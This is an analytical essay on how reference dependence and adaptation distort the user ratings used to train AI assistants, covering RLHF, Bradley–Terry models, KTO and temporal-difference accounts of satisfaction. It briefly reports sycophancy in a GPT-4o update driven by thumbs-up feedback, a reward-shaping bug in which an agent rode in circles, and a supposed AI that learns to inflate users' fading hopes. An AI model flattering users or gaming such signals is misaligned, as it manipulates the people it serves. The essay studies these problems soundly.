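# Reference dependence and adaptation as obstacles to learning welfare from satisfaction signals

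## What a satisfaction signal is and how AI systems learn from it

A satisfaction signal is any report or behaviour that an observer takes as a sign that a person is currently pleased, such as a star rating, a thumbs up, or a choice of one answer over another. Developers of AI assistants collect these signals from paid raters and ordinary users, and train later versions on them. This makes sense only if what pleases people when they give a rating is a decent guide to their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. Psychologists and economists had reasons to doubt this long before chatbots existed. People judge what they get against what they expected or are used to, and their pleasure in a good thing tends to fade even if they still have it.

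Suppose a company improves its assistant so that it gives wrong answers one time in twenty instead of one time in five. In the first week, the share of answers that earn a thumbs up rises from 70% to 85%. Four months later it is back at 70%, although the assistant is still as accurate and people ask it the same sorts of questions. The numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern is familiar. Galak and Redden (2018) report in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* that repeated exposure to a stimulus typically reduces people's enjoyment of it.

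A system trained on the first week's ratings would learn that the new answers are a large improvement, while one trained on the fourth month's would learn that they are worth no more than the old ones were. Averaging the pooled ratings would give an estimate somewhere in between. The ratings alone don't show which, if any, of these estimates is right.

### From ratings to training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the basic steps. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, and train it on examples of instructions and good responses until it can follow requests. People then judge the model's answers, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them,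 and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. This penalty limits how far training can push the assistant towards whatever the reward model happens to score highly.

The judgements come in two main forms. A rating scores one answer by itself, say from 1 to 5, or with a thumb up or down. A comparison sets two answers side by side and asks which is better. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on comparisons, and even when raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, training often keeps only which one won. The usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

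P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's choices most probable. If raters pick A over B 73% of the time, the fitted gap between the scores is about 1; if they pick it 88% of the time, the gap is about 2. The predicted choices depend only on this gap, so adding ten points to every score would change none of them, and the scores have no natural zero. The scores reflect which answer people like better, and how reliably, but not whether either answer does them any good.

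Companies also use feedback that people give during ordinary use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT‑4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, in which the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, OpenAI also gave candidate models to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. User satisfaction can therefore affect both how an assistant is trained and which version the company releases.

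Human approval is far from the only influence on training. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and conformity with its written rules of behaviour among the things its reward signals are meant to capture, and developers can often check answers in mathematics or code automatically. Developers also use AI judgements in place of human ones, and Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. The problems with satisfaction signals affect the part of training that relies on human approval, and outsiders cannot say how large that part is.

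Repeating these steps makes the problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers in production rarely go through them just once and instead keep updating the preference data and reward models. When the new data come from regular users, those users have had months to get used to the previous round's product. Lambert mentions that paid raters' preferences can also shift as they label many examples in a row, while the training method treats each label as independent of the others.

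### Experienced, remembered and decision utility

It is not obvious what a thumbs up measures. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) distinguished several things that economists had called "utility". Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels while it lasts, which is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. Remembered utility is how good or bad a person judges the experience to have been afterwards. Decision utility is the value that a person's choices imply.

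Their opening example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock each time, so the next morning he is indifferent between them. The two toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him but different experienced utility.

People with sound memories can make a similar mistake. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues recount, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra, yet 69% of the 32 volunteers chose it when asked which they would repeat. The proposed explanation is that people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end, and give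 its length almost no weight. A study of colonoscopy patients fits this explanation. The average of peak and end pain correlated at 0.67 with patients' later overall rating, while the length of the procedure correlated at only 0.03. In a trial with 682 patients, leaving the instrument in place for about an extra minute improved how they rated the whole procedure. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came before.

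These were short episodes in which people mostly sat or lay still, and Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may not carry over to other situations. The distinction between decision, remembered and experienced utility still helps sort the signals that AI developers collect. A choice between two answers reveals decision utility. A rating at the end of a long session reports remembered utility. If the cold-water result also holds for conversations, which is a guess, that rating will depend more on the session's best or worst moment and its ending than on how much of the session went well. A thumbs up right after an answer comes closest to experienced utility, but it covers only one moment.

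Kahneman and colleagues also showed that, under a few axioms, the total utility of an episode is the sum over time of how good or bad each moment feels, after rescaling those feelings if necessary. The theory requires the record of each moment to already include every effect of what came before. If yesterday's comforts make today's less pleasant, the total counts only the lesser pleasure that today's comforts give. So if users get less pleasure from the improved assistant as the months pass, even a perfect minute-by-minute record of pleasure would show that decline.

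Whether such a record would also measure welfare depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into the now standard families, much as Parfit (1984) did in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. According to mental-state theories, of which hedonism is the best known, the best life for a person is the happiest one. According to desire theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

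A woman who relies on the improved assistant for her tax questions may no longer feel much when it gets them right. If welfare consists in satisfied desires or objective goods, she may still have everything that made the new version better. If it consists in pleasant states of mind, whether she is still better off depends on whether correct tax returns make the rest of her year more pleasant, and her thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings don't record that either. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Kahneman and colleagues left the question open and offered their measure only for cases where a separate value judgement has already identified felt experience as what counts.

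### The two obstacles, stated exactly

The simplest formal account of how pleasure depends on the past goes back to the psychologist Harry Helson, who proposed in the 1940s that people respond to the distance between a stimulus and an "adaptation level", the level that feels neutral to them. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, give a later version in which the recent past counts for more:

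u_t = f(X_t − AL_t)

AL_t = a·X_(t−1) + (1 − a)·AL_(t−1)

X is the objective level of something good on a given day, such as hours of sunshine or encyclopedias sold. AL is the adaptation level, which serves as the reference point, and u is how the person feels about X. The function f increases with its input and equals zero when its input is zero. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the reference point adjusts to changes in X. Frederick and Loewenstein work through an example week in which a is 0.5, f leaves its input unchanged, and X was steady at 3 before the week began.

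| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level (X) | 3 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reference point (AL) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| Feeling (u) | 0 | +2 | +8 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Tuesday and Friday are objectively the same day. Tuesday feels good and Friday feels bad, because Wednesday's 12 raised the standard in the meantime. This is reference dependence, and the obstacle it creates is that equal outcomes get unequal ratings whenever the reference points differ. Two people can receive the same correct answer from the same assistant and rate it differently because one of them came from a worse product and the other from a better one. A training process that has the ratings and lacks the reference points cannot separate a poor answer from a high standard. (Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, gives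 a reference point the same central role.)

From Friday to Sunday the level stays at 5 and the feeling shrinks towards zero. This is adaptation, and it is an obstacle because a lasting benefit stops showing in the ratings. The same happens with the improved assistant. If its quality rises from 3 to 5 and stays there, the feeling runs +2, +1, +0.5 and so on down, while the benefit remains as large as on the first day. If the company then withdrew the improvement, users who had fully adapted would register −2.

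Lasting harms fade from the ratings by the same route, which seems to me the more worrying case.

If an assistant began wasting a little of every user's time each day, its ratings would fall at first and then recover, even though nobody had fixed the problem.

The two obstacles overlap, but each can occur without the other. Ratings can depend on a fixed reference point, such as one set by an advertisement or a friend's report, without any fading of feelings. Feelings can also fade while the reference point stays the same, which Frederick and Loewenstein call desensitization. A desensitized person responds less to everything, including improvements, whereas a person whose reference point has moved remains sensitive to differences and may become more so. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a prisoner who at first finds a seven-foot cell and a nine-foot cell about equally miserable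 but, once he has adapted to the smaller cell, cares a good deal about getting the larger one.

A designer who knew f, a and the starting level could in principle work backwards from the ratings to X, but the exceptions that Frederick and Loewenstein collect suggest this would be hard. Some things are pleasant in themselves, so an average pizza still tastes good to someone who eats pizza often. Some responses grow with exposure, such as irritation with a disliked roommate. The reference point is also not always an average of the recent past. Russian émigrés who had lost their fortunes in the 1917 revolution kept judging their circumstances against their former wealth for the rest of their lives, while a Christmas bonus probably does not make January's ordinary salary less satisfying.

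Side-by-side comparisons avoid part of the problem with single ratings. The same person judges both answers at the same moment, presumably against the same reference point, and since f rises with X, the better answer should win wherever that point lies. But the comparison ranks only the answers on offer, so if both are far better than anything available a year ago, the choice between them does not reflect that improvement. The reference point can also distort the size of the learned gap. Like the prisoner with his two cells, a rater may find two answers nearly equal at one reference point and clearly different at another, and the Bradley–Terry formula would then give the same pair different score gaps in the two cases.

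### How plain error and deception differ

Developers have long known that human feedback contains mistakes. Raters misread answers, get tired and click the wrong button. The common way to allow for this, which Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, is to assume that people choose the better option most of the time and otherwise err at random:

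P(c) ∝ exp(β·E[U(c)])

The probability of a choice c grows with its expected utility, and β sets how reliably the person chooses the best option, from choosing at random when β is zero to always choosing it as β approaches infinity. With only two options, this has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model. Random errors of this kind average out as ratings accumulate. Tan and colleagues object that people depart from the model systematically, and that training an AI to match a person's preferences treats those preferences as static.

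Both complaints clearly apply to adaptation. When the woman with the tax questions doesn't press the thumbs-up, she is correctly reporting that she is no longer especially pleased. A million more ratings like hers would give a very precise estimate of how pleased users are after the pleasure has faded. Averaging over many users would help if their reference points varied at random, but everyone who uses the improved assistant gets used to it over the same few months.

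Deceiving the rater is a different failure, in which the person approves because she believes something false about the answer, such as that a made-up court case is real. Parfit considers someone who strongly wants not to be deceived and never finds out that he has been. The deception makes him worse off if his desires about his own life count, even if he stays content, but not if only the felt quality of his life counts. Flattery is a related problem, though a flattered user need not believe anything false. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

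Asking again, or asking more people, reduces random error, and telling the rater the truth about the answer corrects deception. Neither helps with the adapted user, who already knows that her assistant is accurate and will give the same lukewarm rating if asked again. Reminding her how often the old version was wrong might well raise her rating, but only by changing her reference point, without telling her anything new about the answer she is rating.

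## How prospect theory applies to ratings of AI

In the adaptation-level formula, f can be any rising curve that passes through zero. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles, gives the curve a definite shape. With that shape and some numbers, we can work out how far a moving reference point would distort ratings of AI answers, and whether asking people to choose between two answers avoids the distortion.

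### The value function

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that a person judges a gamble by gains and losses from a reference point, not by the total wealth it might leave her with, as economists had usually assumed. They compared this to touch, where the same object feels hot or cold depending on the temperature to which the hand has adapted. In their theory, the value of a gain or loss grows more slowly as it gets larger, so the difference between winning 100 and winning 200 seems greater than the difference between winning 1,100 and winning 1,200. Losses also weigh more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

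The 1979 evidence came from hypothetical problems. In one, 82% of 68 people preferred a gamble with a 25% chance of winning 4,000 and another 25% chance of winning 2,000 to a gamble with a 25% chance of winning 6,000. When the sums were losses, 70% of 64 people preferred the 25% chance of losing 6,000. Both results make sense if gaining or losing 6,000 matters less to people than the combined effect of gaining or losing 4,000 and 2,000 separately.

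The formula that most later work uses dates from 1992:

v(x) = x^0.88 if x is zero or more

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 if x is negative

Here x is the outcome minus the reference point. The exponent of 0.88 makes the curve flatten slightly in both directions, and 2.25 is the loss aversion coefficient. Both figures are medians across 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, whom Tversky and Kahneman (1992) recruited for *Advances in Prospect Theory*. Each student received a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions of choosing between money gambles and sure sums on a computer. The raw choices show loss aversion more directly. To accept an even chance of losing $50, $100 or $150, the median student wanted a possible win of $101, $202 or $280, respectively.

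The figures for prospect theory's curve are widely used but rest on little data. The curve also describes decision utility, or what people choose, and specifically their choices about money. Applying it to a thumbs up assumes that people value the quality of an answer as they value money, and that satisfaction follows the same curve as choice. Kahneman and Tversky expected the curve's main properties to hold for other things people care about, such as quality of life. Its shape is probably a better guide to ratings of AI than the exact figures.

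### What sets the reference point

Kahneman and Tversky normally took the reference point to be what the person already has, but they allowed exceptions. For example, an unexpected tax deduction from a pay cheque feels like a loss rather than a smaller gain, and a business owner who comes through a slump better than her competitors may count a small loss as a gain.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed as a general rule what had earlier been treated as an exception, that the reference point is what the person recently expected. A salary of $50,000 is then a loss to an employee who expected $60,000, even if she used to earn less than $50,000. They argued that current possessions are an especially poor reference point for things like food, entertainment and travel, which nobody owns beforehand. If only possessions counted, someone who misses a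 concert she expected to attend would feel no different from someone who never expected to go. Users don't own a chatbot's answer beforehand either, so the same argument applies to it.

Their model also adds something that the adaptation-level formula lacks:

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

The outcome is c and the reference point is r. The term m(c), which they call consumption utility, is the value of the outcome regardless of what the person expected. The function μ has the properties of Kahneman and Tversky's value function and adds the sense of gain or loss. (If r is an expectation, this second term comes close to a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received, with any change in prospects, and what had been predicted.)

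The extra term changes how adaptation affects ratings. Suppose m equals quality and μ has the 1992 shape. When the assistant's quality rises from 3 to 5, a user's satisfaction jumps from 3 to about 6.8 on the first day, then settles at 5 once she has come to expect the better answers. Under the adaptation-level formula, it would return to where it started. So if ratings contain an absolute part of this kind, the later ratings are accurate and the early ones exaggerate the improvement. Galak and Redden's finding that enjoyment typically declines with repetition fits either account, and distinguishing them would require knowing where the decline stops.

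People often don't have a single expectation. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a person compares the outcome with everything she thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought it. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and gets $50 is relieved not to get $0 and disappointed not to get $100, and loss aversion makes the disappointment stronger. The same calculation puts erratic assistants at a disadvantage. If a user expects answers of quality 3 half the time and 7 the other half, an answer of quality 5 gives her a gain–loss feeling of about −1.15, whereas a user who confidently expected a 5 would feel neither gain nor loss. Kőszegi and Rabin say they know of no evidence on whether the disappointment outweighs the relief in such cases.

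The reference point also depends on timing. In the model, it is what the person believed between first focusing on the outcome and shortly before it occurred. Someone who learns five minutes ahead that a long-expected $100 isn't coming will still feel its absence as a loss. By that logic, a warning printed just above a chatbot's answer may come too late to lower the user's standard. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that deciding which expectations count as recent takes judgement. A daily user's expectations of an assistant might come from last week's answers, the launch advertisement, or how easy she thought her question was.

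Experiments have not settled whether expectations are the right reference point. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, gave people choices between gambles with payoffs of up to a week's salary and estimated which of six reference-point rules each person followed. More than 60% used either the status quo or a rule called MaxMin, which sets the reference point at the most a person can be sure of getting. If one gamble pays 100 or 0 and the other pays 75 or 25, the MaxMin reference point is 25. At most 20% of participants used a rule based on expectations.

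*Reference Point Formation*, by Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues, also found that the status quo was the most common reference point, followed by the experimenter's stated expectation of what participants would earn and then the average earnings expected of their peers. A sizeable share of people used several reference points at once. *Price Expectations and Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Rutledge, Alladi and Cheung, 2022) tested Kőszegi and Rabin's model by asking mug owners for the lowest price they would accept, while varying the price in a separate scenario in which they would have to sell. The asking prices moved in the predicted direction, by between 0.79 and 2.06 Australian dollars, but the effect was not statistically significant.

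By 2018, laboratory evidence that people's reference points depend on their expectations was mixed, and Heffetz (2018) tried to explain why in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) gave a partial answer in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*. People who care more about gains than losses should react to these experiments in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, so an average over both groups can hide a real effect. The researchers therefore measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before running the main test. Attitudes varied widely, which is evidence against everyone being loss-averse, and the differences in how people then reacted were consistent with reference points based on expectations.

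Laboratory gambles may also understate how much expectations matter when people rate chatbots. Someone who sees a gamble for the first time has little to base an expectation on, unlike someone who has used the same assistant for a year. The expectation-based rules that Baillon and colleagues tested used only the gamble itself. Experiments that vary what AI users expect could test whether expectations affect their ratings. But a developer seems unlikely to find one rule that gives every user's reference point.

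### One rating, or a choice between two

Suppose two answers to the same question have quality 4 and quality 6, and three users have reference points of 3, 5 and 7. The 1992 formula gives these values:

| Reference point | Value of the 4 | Value of the 6 | Gap | Predicted share choosing the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.00 | +2.63 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 5 | −2.25 | +1.00 | 3.25 | 96% |
| 7 | −5.92 | −2.25 | 3.67 | 98% |

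A single rating mixes an answer's quality with the user's reference point. An answer of quality 4 pleases a user who expected a 3 exactly as much as an answer of quality 6 pleases a user who expected a 5. If the second user had expected a 7, the 6 would disappoint them, and a developer who collected one rating from each user would rank the worse answer higher. Adding Kőszegi and Rabin's absolute term for quality does not correct the ranking, because the 4 then scores 5 and the 6 scores 3.75.

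Side-by-side choices keep the right order, since the 6 wins in every row. The order could still flip if the rater held the two answers to different standards, for instance because she recognised that one came from a product she thinks highly of. Hiding the source of each answer guards against that.

The size of the gap, however, depends on the reference point. If value were a straight line with the same slope for gains and losses, the reference point would cancel out and the gap would be 2 in every row. With the 1992 curve, it is about 1.6, 3.3 or 3.7. Most of the variation comes from loss aversion. The exponent alone would give gaps of 1.6, 2 and 1.6, while loss aversion alone would give 2, 3.25 and 4.5. For a person with the same exponent who weighs losses half as much as gains, the gap would shrink as the standard rises, from 1.6 to 1.5 to 0.8. Given the wide differences that Campos-Mercade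 and colleagues found, a developer could not even be sure of the direction of the error.

The last column of the table uses the Bradley–Terry formula and assumes that one unit of value equals one unit of score. Fitting a reward model separately to each of the three kinds of user would give three different strengths of preference for the same pair of answers. Fitting one model to equal numbers of all three would give a score gap of about 2.5, which matches none of the groups and differs from the true quality difference of 2.

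These differences affect the assistant's behaviour. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard result for training with a penalty for straying from the starting model. At the optimum, the odds of the assistant giving the better answer rather than the worse one equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the three gaps multiply the odds by about 5, 26 and 39. Training favours the better answer in all three cases, but the multiplier for the raters with the highest standard is nearly eight times the smallest one. This matters when a developer must trade one aim off against another. If raters had high expectations of accuracy and low expectations of tone, training would give accuracy extra weight merely because they were harder to please about it.

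More encouragingly, raters may follow the MaxMin rule. They would then take the better of two finished answers as their reference point, because they can be sure of getting it. The gap would be about 4.1 whatever the rater was used to. That is still the wrong size, but it would be wrong in the same way for everyone. However, Baillon and colleagues inferred this rule from choices between money gambles, and raters comparing paragraphs may do something else.

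Even perfect pairwise data would not show whether people are pleased. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that two reward functions can predict the same choices and the same best assistant yet imply different felt values, if the reference point stays fixed. Raising every score by the same amount would leave every choice unchanged, but it could move a set of answers from below the reference point, where they disappoint, to above it, where they count as gains.

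### KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues then built a prospect-theory value function into training. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer, whereas the main alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other. Since a thumbs up or down is already such a label, KTO suits data from deployed assistants well.

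Neither method trains a separate reward model. They read a reward off the assistant's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely. KTO then minimises the average, over all labelled answers, of

λ_y − v(x, y)

where v depends on the label:

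v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable answer

v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable answer

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. It replaces the 1992 curve, which made training numerically unstable, and also flattens in both directions. The number β sets how quickly it flattens, and z₀ is the reference point. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable labels count, and λ_y is whichever of the two applies. To lower the loss, the model has to make desirable answers more likely by a wider margin than z₀ and keep the margin for undesirable answers below z₀.

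In theory, z₀ is the average of r over all the answers the model might give to the prompt, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Computing that exactly would take too long, so KTO estimates it from the current small batch of examples. It pairs each prompt with the answer to a different prompt and averages r over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it uses zero. Every example in the batch gets the same z₀.

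z₀ measures how much the model's probabilities have changed since training began, which is unrelated to what the user expected. It starts at zero in every training run, and within a batch it is the same for a newcomer as for someone with three years' experience. Ethayarajh and colleagues justify z₀ by assuming that people judge an answer against all the answers the model could have given. A regular user's standard probably does depend on what her assistant usually produces, but z₀ does not measure how good those usual answers are.

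KTO also uses prospect theory in the opposite direction from a correction for adaptation. Such a correction would start with the ratings and infer the quality of the answers. KTO takes the ratings as given and applies the prospect theory curve to the model's own reward. Suppose a user gives a correct tax answer a thumbs up in the first week and a thumbs down in the fourth month because she has come to expect more. KTO trains the assistant towards that answer the first time and away from it the second.

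KTO nearly ignores an example whose label strongly contradicts what the model has already learned, because its value curve is flat at both ends. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as an advantage when labels are noisy, and it would give some accidental protection against ratings from the occasional disgruntled user. But with its default weights, KTO favours the majority when labels conflict, and users who adapt over the same months can become the majority.

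On the usual tests, KTO matched or beat DPO for models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5% on a set of school mathematics problems, against 40.0% with DPO. KTO without the reference point still scored 49.5%, so most of its advantage there did not depend on the reference point. The recommended settings also don't resemble human loss aversion. The default gives desirable and undesirable answers equal weight, and with equal numbers of each, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times as heavily as the undesirable ones. Loss aversion of 2.25 would mean weighting them only about 0.44 times as heavily. They suggest giving undesirable answers more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters most.

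Much of the training data also did not directly record anyone's satisfaction. For most of the experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues split existing pairs of answers and labelled the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable, an assumption they call naive. An answer could therefore be labelled desirable only because the other was worse. The feedback behind the mathematics result was synthetic, so it did not reflect any user's expectations. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text, and they leave it to future work to find the right curve and reference point for each person.

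Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted KTO to image generators and compared a curve that flattens throughout, one that steepens throughout, and the S-shape. The S-shape worked best. This is weak evidence that the people who judged the images felt gains and losses that way, since the S-shape could have worked best simply because it discounts bad labels. Li and colleagues also took their reference point from the batch, and counted an image as desirable if anyone had ever preferred it to another.

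In 2026 researchers still describe KTO as a working alternative to training on pairs. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, say it handles very unbalanced data and matches or exceeds methods like DPO, though they test their own method only against DPO and a variant called SimPO. They object that DPO and SimPO train on the gap between a winning and a losing answer, which can make both less likely as long as the losing answer falls further. They add a term that rewards the model for keeping the winning answer likely. This restores an absolute level to the model's probabilities, but the label "winning" still comes from a comparison.

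## Satisfaction as a prediction error, and what its sum measures

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the reference point is what a person expected of the current outcome. People also have expectations about what will happen later, and news about the future can please or upset them before they have gained or lost anything. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in machine learning, accounts for both kinds of expectation, and several researchers have used it as a model of happiness. It is also exact enough to answer a question that matters for training: whether a developer who could record a person's satisfaction at every moment could add it up to find how much good that person had received.

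### The temporal-difference error

A temporal-difference learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward it will get from situation s onwards. Later rewards count for less. A reward one step away is worth γ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. When the learner receives a reward r and moves from s to a new situation s′, it calculates the temporal-difference error:

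δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error is positive when things go better than expected, either because the reward was large or because the new situation is more promising. The learner then corrects V(s) by a fraction of δ. It can learn from each step this way, without waiting for all the rewards to arrive.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal an error of this kind. In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired in a burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the juice would normally have arrived.

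The formula gives the same pattern. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the monkey can't predict when the light will come on.

| | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| After training, juice arrives | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| After training, no juice | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In each row the errors add up to the juice that the monkey actually got. Training moves the good surprise from the juice to the light without changing the total. (The recordings themselves come from single cells and do not show how the monkey felt.)

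### Happiness as an error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed that an agent's happiness is its temporal-difference error. They set aside whether such agents feel anything, and they distinguished happiness from pleasure, which they identified with the reward r. One of their arguments is that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the agent's problem unchanged, since whatever was best before is still best. If happiness were reward, the addition would make the agent much happier, but under their definition it makes no difference once the agent's expectations have adjusted.

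They divide happiness into "payout", the reward compared with the reward expected, and "good news", the change in what the agent expects from the future. In their example, Mary gets an unexpected free drink on a budget airline just as the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall. If she had been afraid of flying and expected a crash all along, the announcement would have changed her expectations little, and she would have been glad of the drink.

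An agent can therefore be happy because it was lucky or because it expected too little. Once it knows its world perfectly, only luck can make it happy or unhappy, and luck averages out. Daswani and Leike prove that such an agent has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does and however much reward its world offers. They use this to explain why people seem to return to a baseline after very good or bad events: they learn to predict their new lives correctly. Daswani and Leike concede that this does not explain why some people have a higher baseline than others, and their test on people's happiness reports was inconclusive.

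If a thumbs up measured this kind of happiness, long-time users of an excellent assistant and of a poor one would be equally satisfied on average, because both groups would know what to expect.

### The sum when expectations stay fixed

An average of zero makes the signal look useless, but the monkey's table suggests otherwise. The general result, worked out here, needs only one line of algebra. Suppose the person's expectations V do not change. Add up her satisfaction over time, discounting later moments by the same γ that she uses:

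δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V(s₀)

Every expectation after the first appears in the sum twice, added when the person moves into a situation and subtracted when she leaves it, so the two cancel. The sum is therefore the total reward minus her starting expectation. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives the same identity for expected values, also assuming that the estimates are fixed or change slowly.

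The person's starting expectation doesn't depend on what the assistant does later. So if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) gives her more total satisfaction than another, it also gives her more total reward, even if her expectations are absurd. Over-optimism lowers her total satisfaction, but by the same amount under every policy.

An example from Daswani and Leike shows why a developer needs the whole sum. An agent can stay where it is and receive no reward, or move and receive −1 at first, then 2 at every later step. With γ at 0.5, the discounted return from moving is −1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 1. If the agent expects roughly nothing and never revises that, its satisfaction is about −1 at the first step and +2 at each step after, so the discounted total is also about 1. A developer who looked only at the first rating would conclude that moving was a mistake.

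The result is closely related to work on "shaping", in which programmers add extra rewards to help a system learn faster. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) examines which additions leave the best policy unchanged. A safe addition has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ can be any function of the situation. If Φ is the person's expectation V, the reward plus this addition is exactly her satisfaction. An AI trained on the satisfaction of a person with fixed expectations would therefore have the same optimal policy as an AI trained on her rewards. The paper also proves a converse, that any other change except rescaling can lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

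Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* adds that, for several common learning methods, this kind of shaping has the same effect as giving the learner different starting estimates. So the person's expectations would act like the AI's starting estimates, which it corrects as it learns.

In practice, the result can fail if the developer stops the sum before the end or doesn't discount as the user does. Stopping after T steps leaves an extra γᵀV(s_T), which counts the user's unfulfilled expectations as if they were rewards. A thumbs up given straight after an answer is the extreme case, with T = 1. If the user discounts but the developer adds up her ratings without discounting them, the sum contains an extra −(1 − γ)V(s) for every later situation, which penalises the assistant for keeping her in situations where she expects good things.

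People also start with different expectations, so the sum can rank policies for one person but cannot show which of two people is better off. A user who began with high expectations can have a lower sum than one who began with low expectations, even if she received more.

### What happens when expectations change

The most demanding condition is that expectations stay fixed, since people obviously learn. Let V_t be the person's expectations at step t. The discounted sum is then the total reward, minus the starting expectation V₀(s₀), plus a remainder:

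Σ γᵗ [V_(t−1)(s_t) − V_t(s_t)], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Each term compares two estimates of the same situation. V_(t−1)(s_t) is what the person expected of the situation when she entered it, and it counted towards her satisfaction at the time. V_t(s_t) is the standard against which she judges what happens next. If the second estimate is lower than the first and she didn't feel the drop, the remainder increases.

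For example, suppose an interviewer tells a job applicant that she is almost certain to be hired, and her hopes rise by 5. If a rejection letter then arrives, her satisfaction is +5 followed by −5. The sum is zero, ignoring discounting, which is correct because she didn't get the job. But if the company never writes, her hope may fade over the following weeks without any moment of disappointment. The sum then stays at +5, although she still has no job, and another such interview would add another 5. This error grows whenever she feels her expectations rise but doesn't feel them fall, and an AI that learned to maximise the sum might learn to bring this about.

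Programmers ran into a version of this problem with reward shaping. In one case, a system learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned extra reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues traced well-known shaping bugs to added rewards that lack the safe form.

The remainder can also be negative, as it is under ordinary adaptation. Suppose a person gets a benefit worth 1 every day forever, starts out expecting nothing, and has a γ of 0.9. Her discounted reward totals 10. If she never adjusts her expectations, her satisfaction is 1 every day, and its discounted sum is also 10. If she corrects her estimate by half of each day's error, her satisfaction shrinks by 5% a day and its discounted sum is only 6.9. The remainder is −3.1 because her expectations rose a little after each day's benefit and her satisfaction did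 not include those increases.

### When the reference point only follows the past

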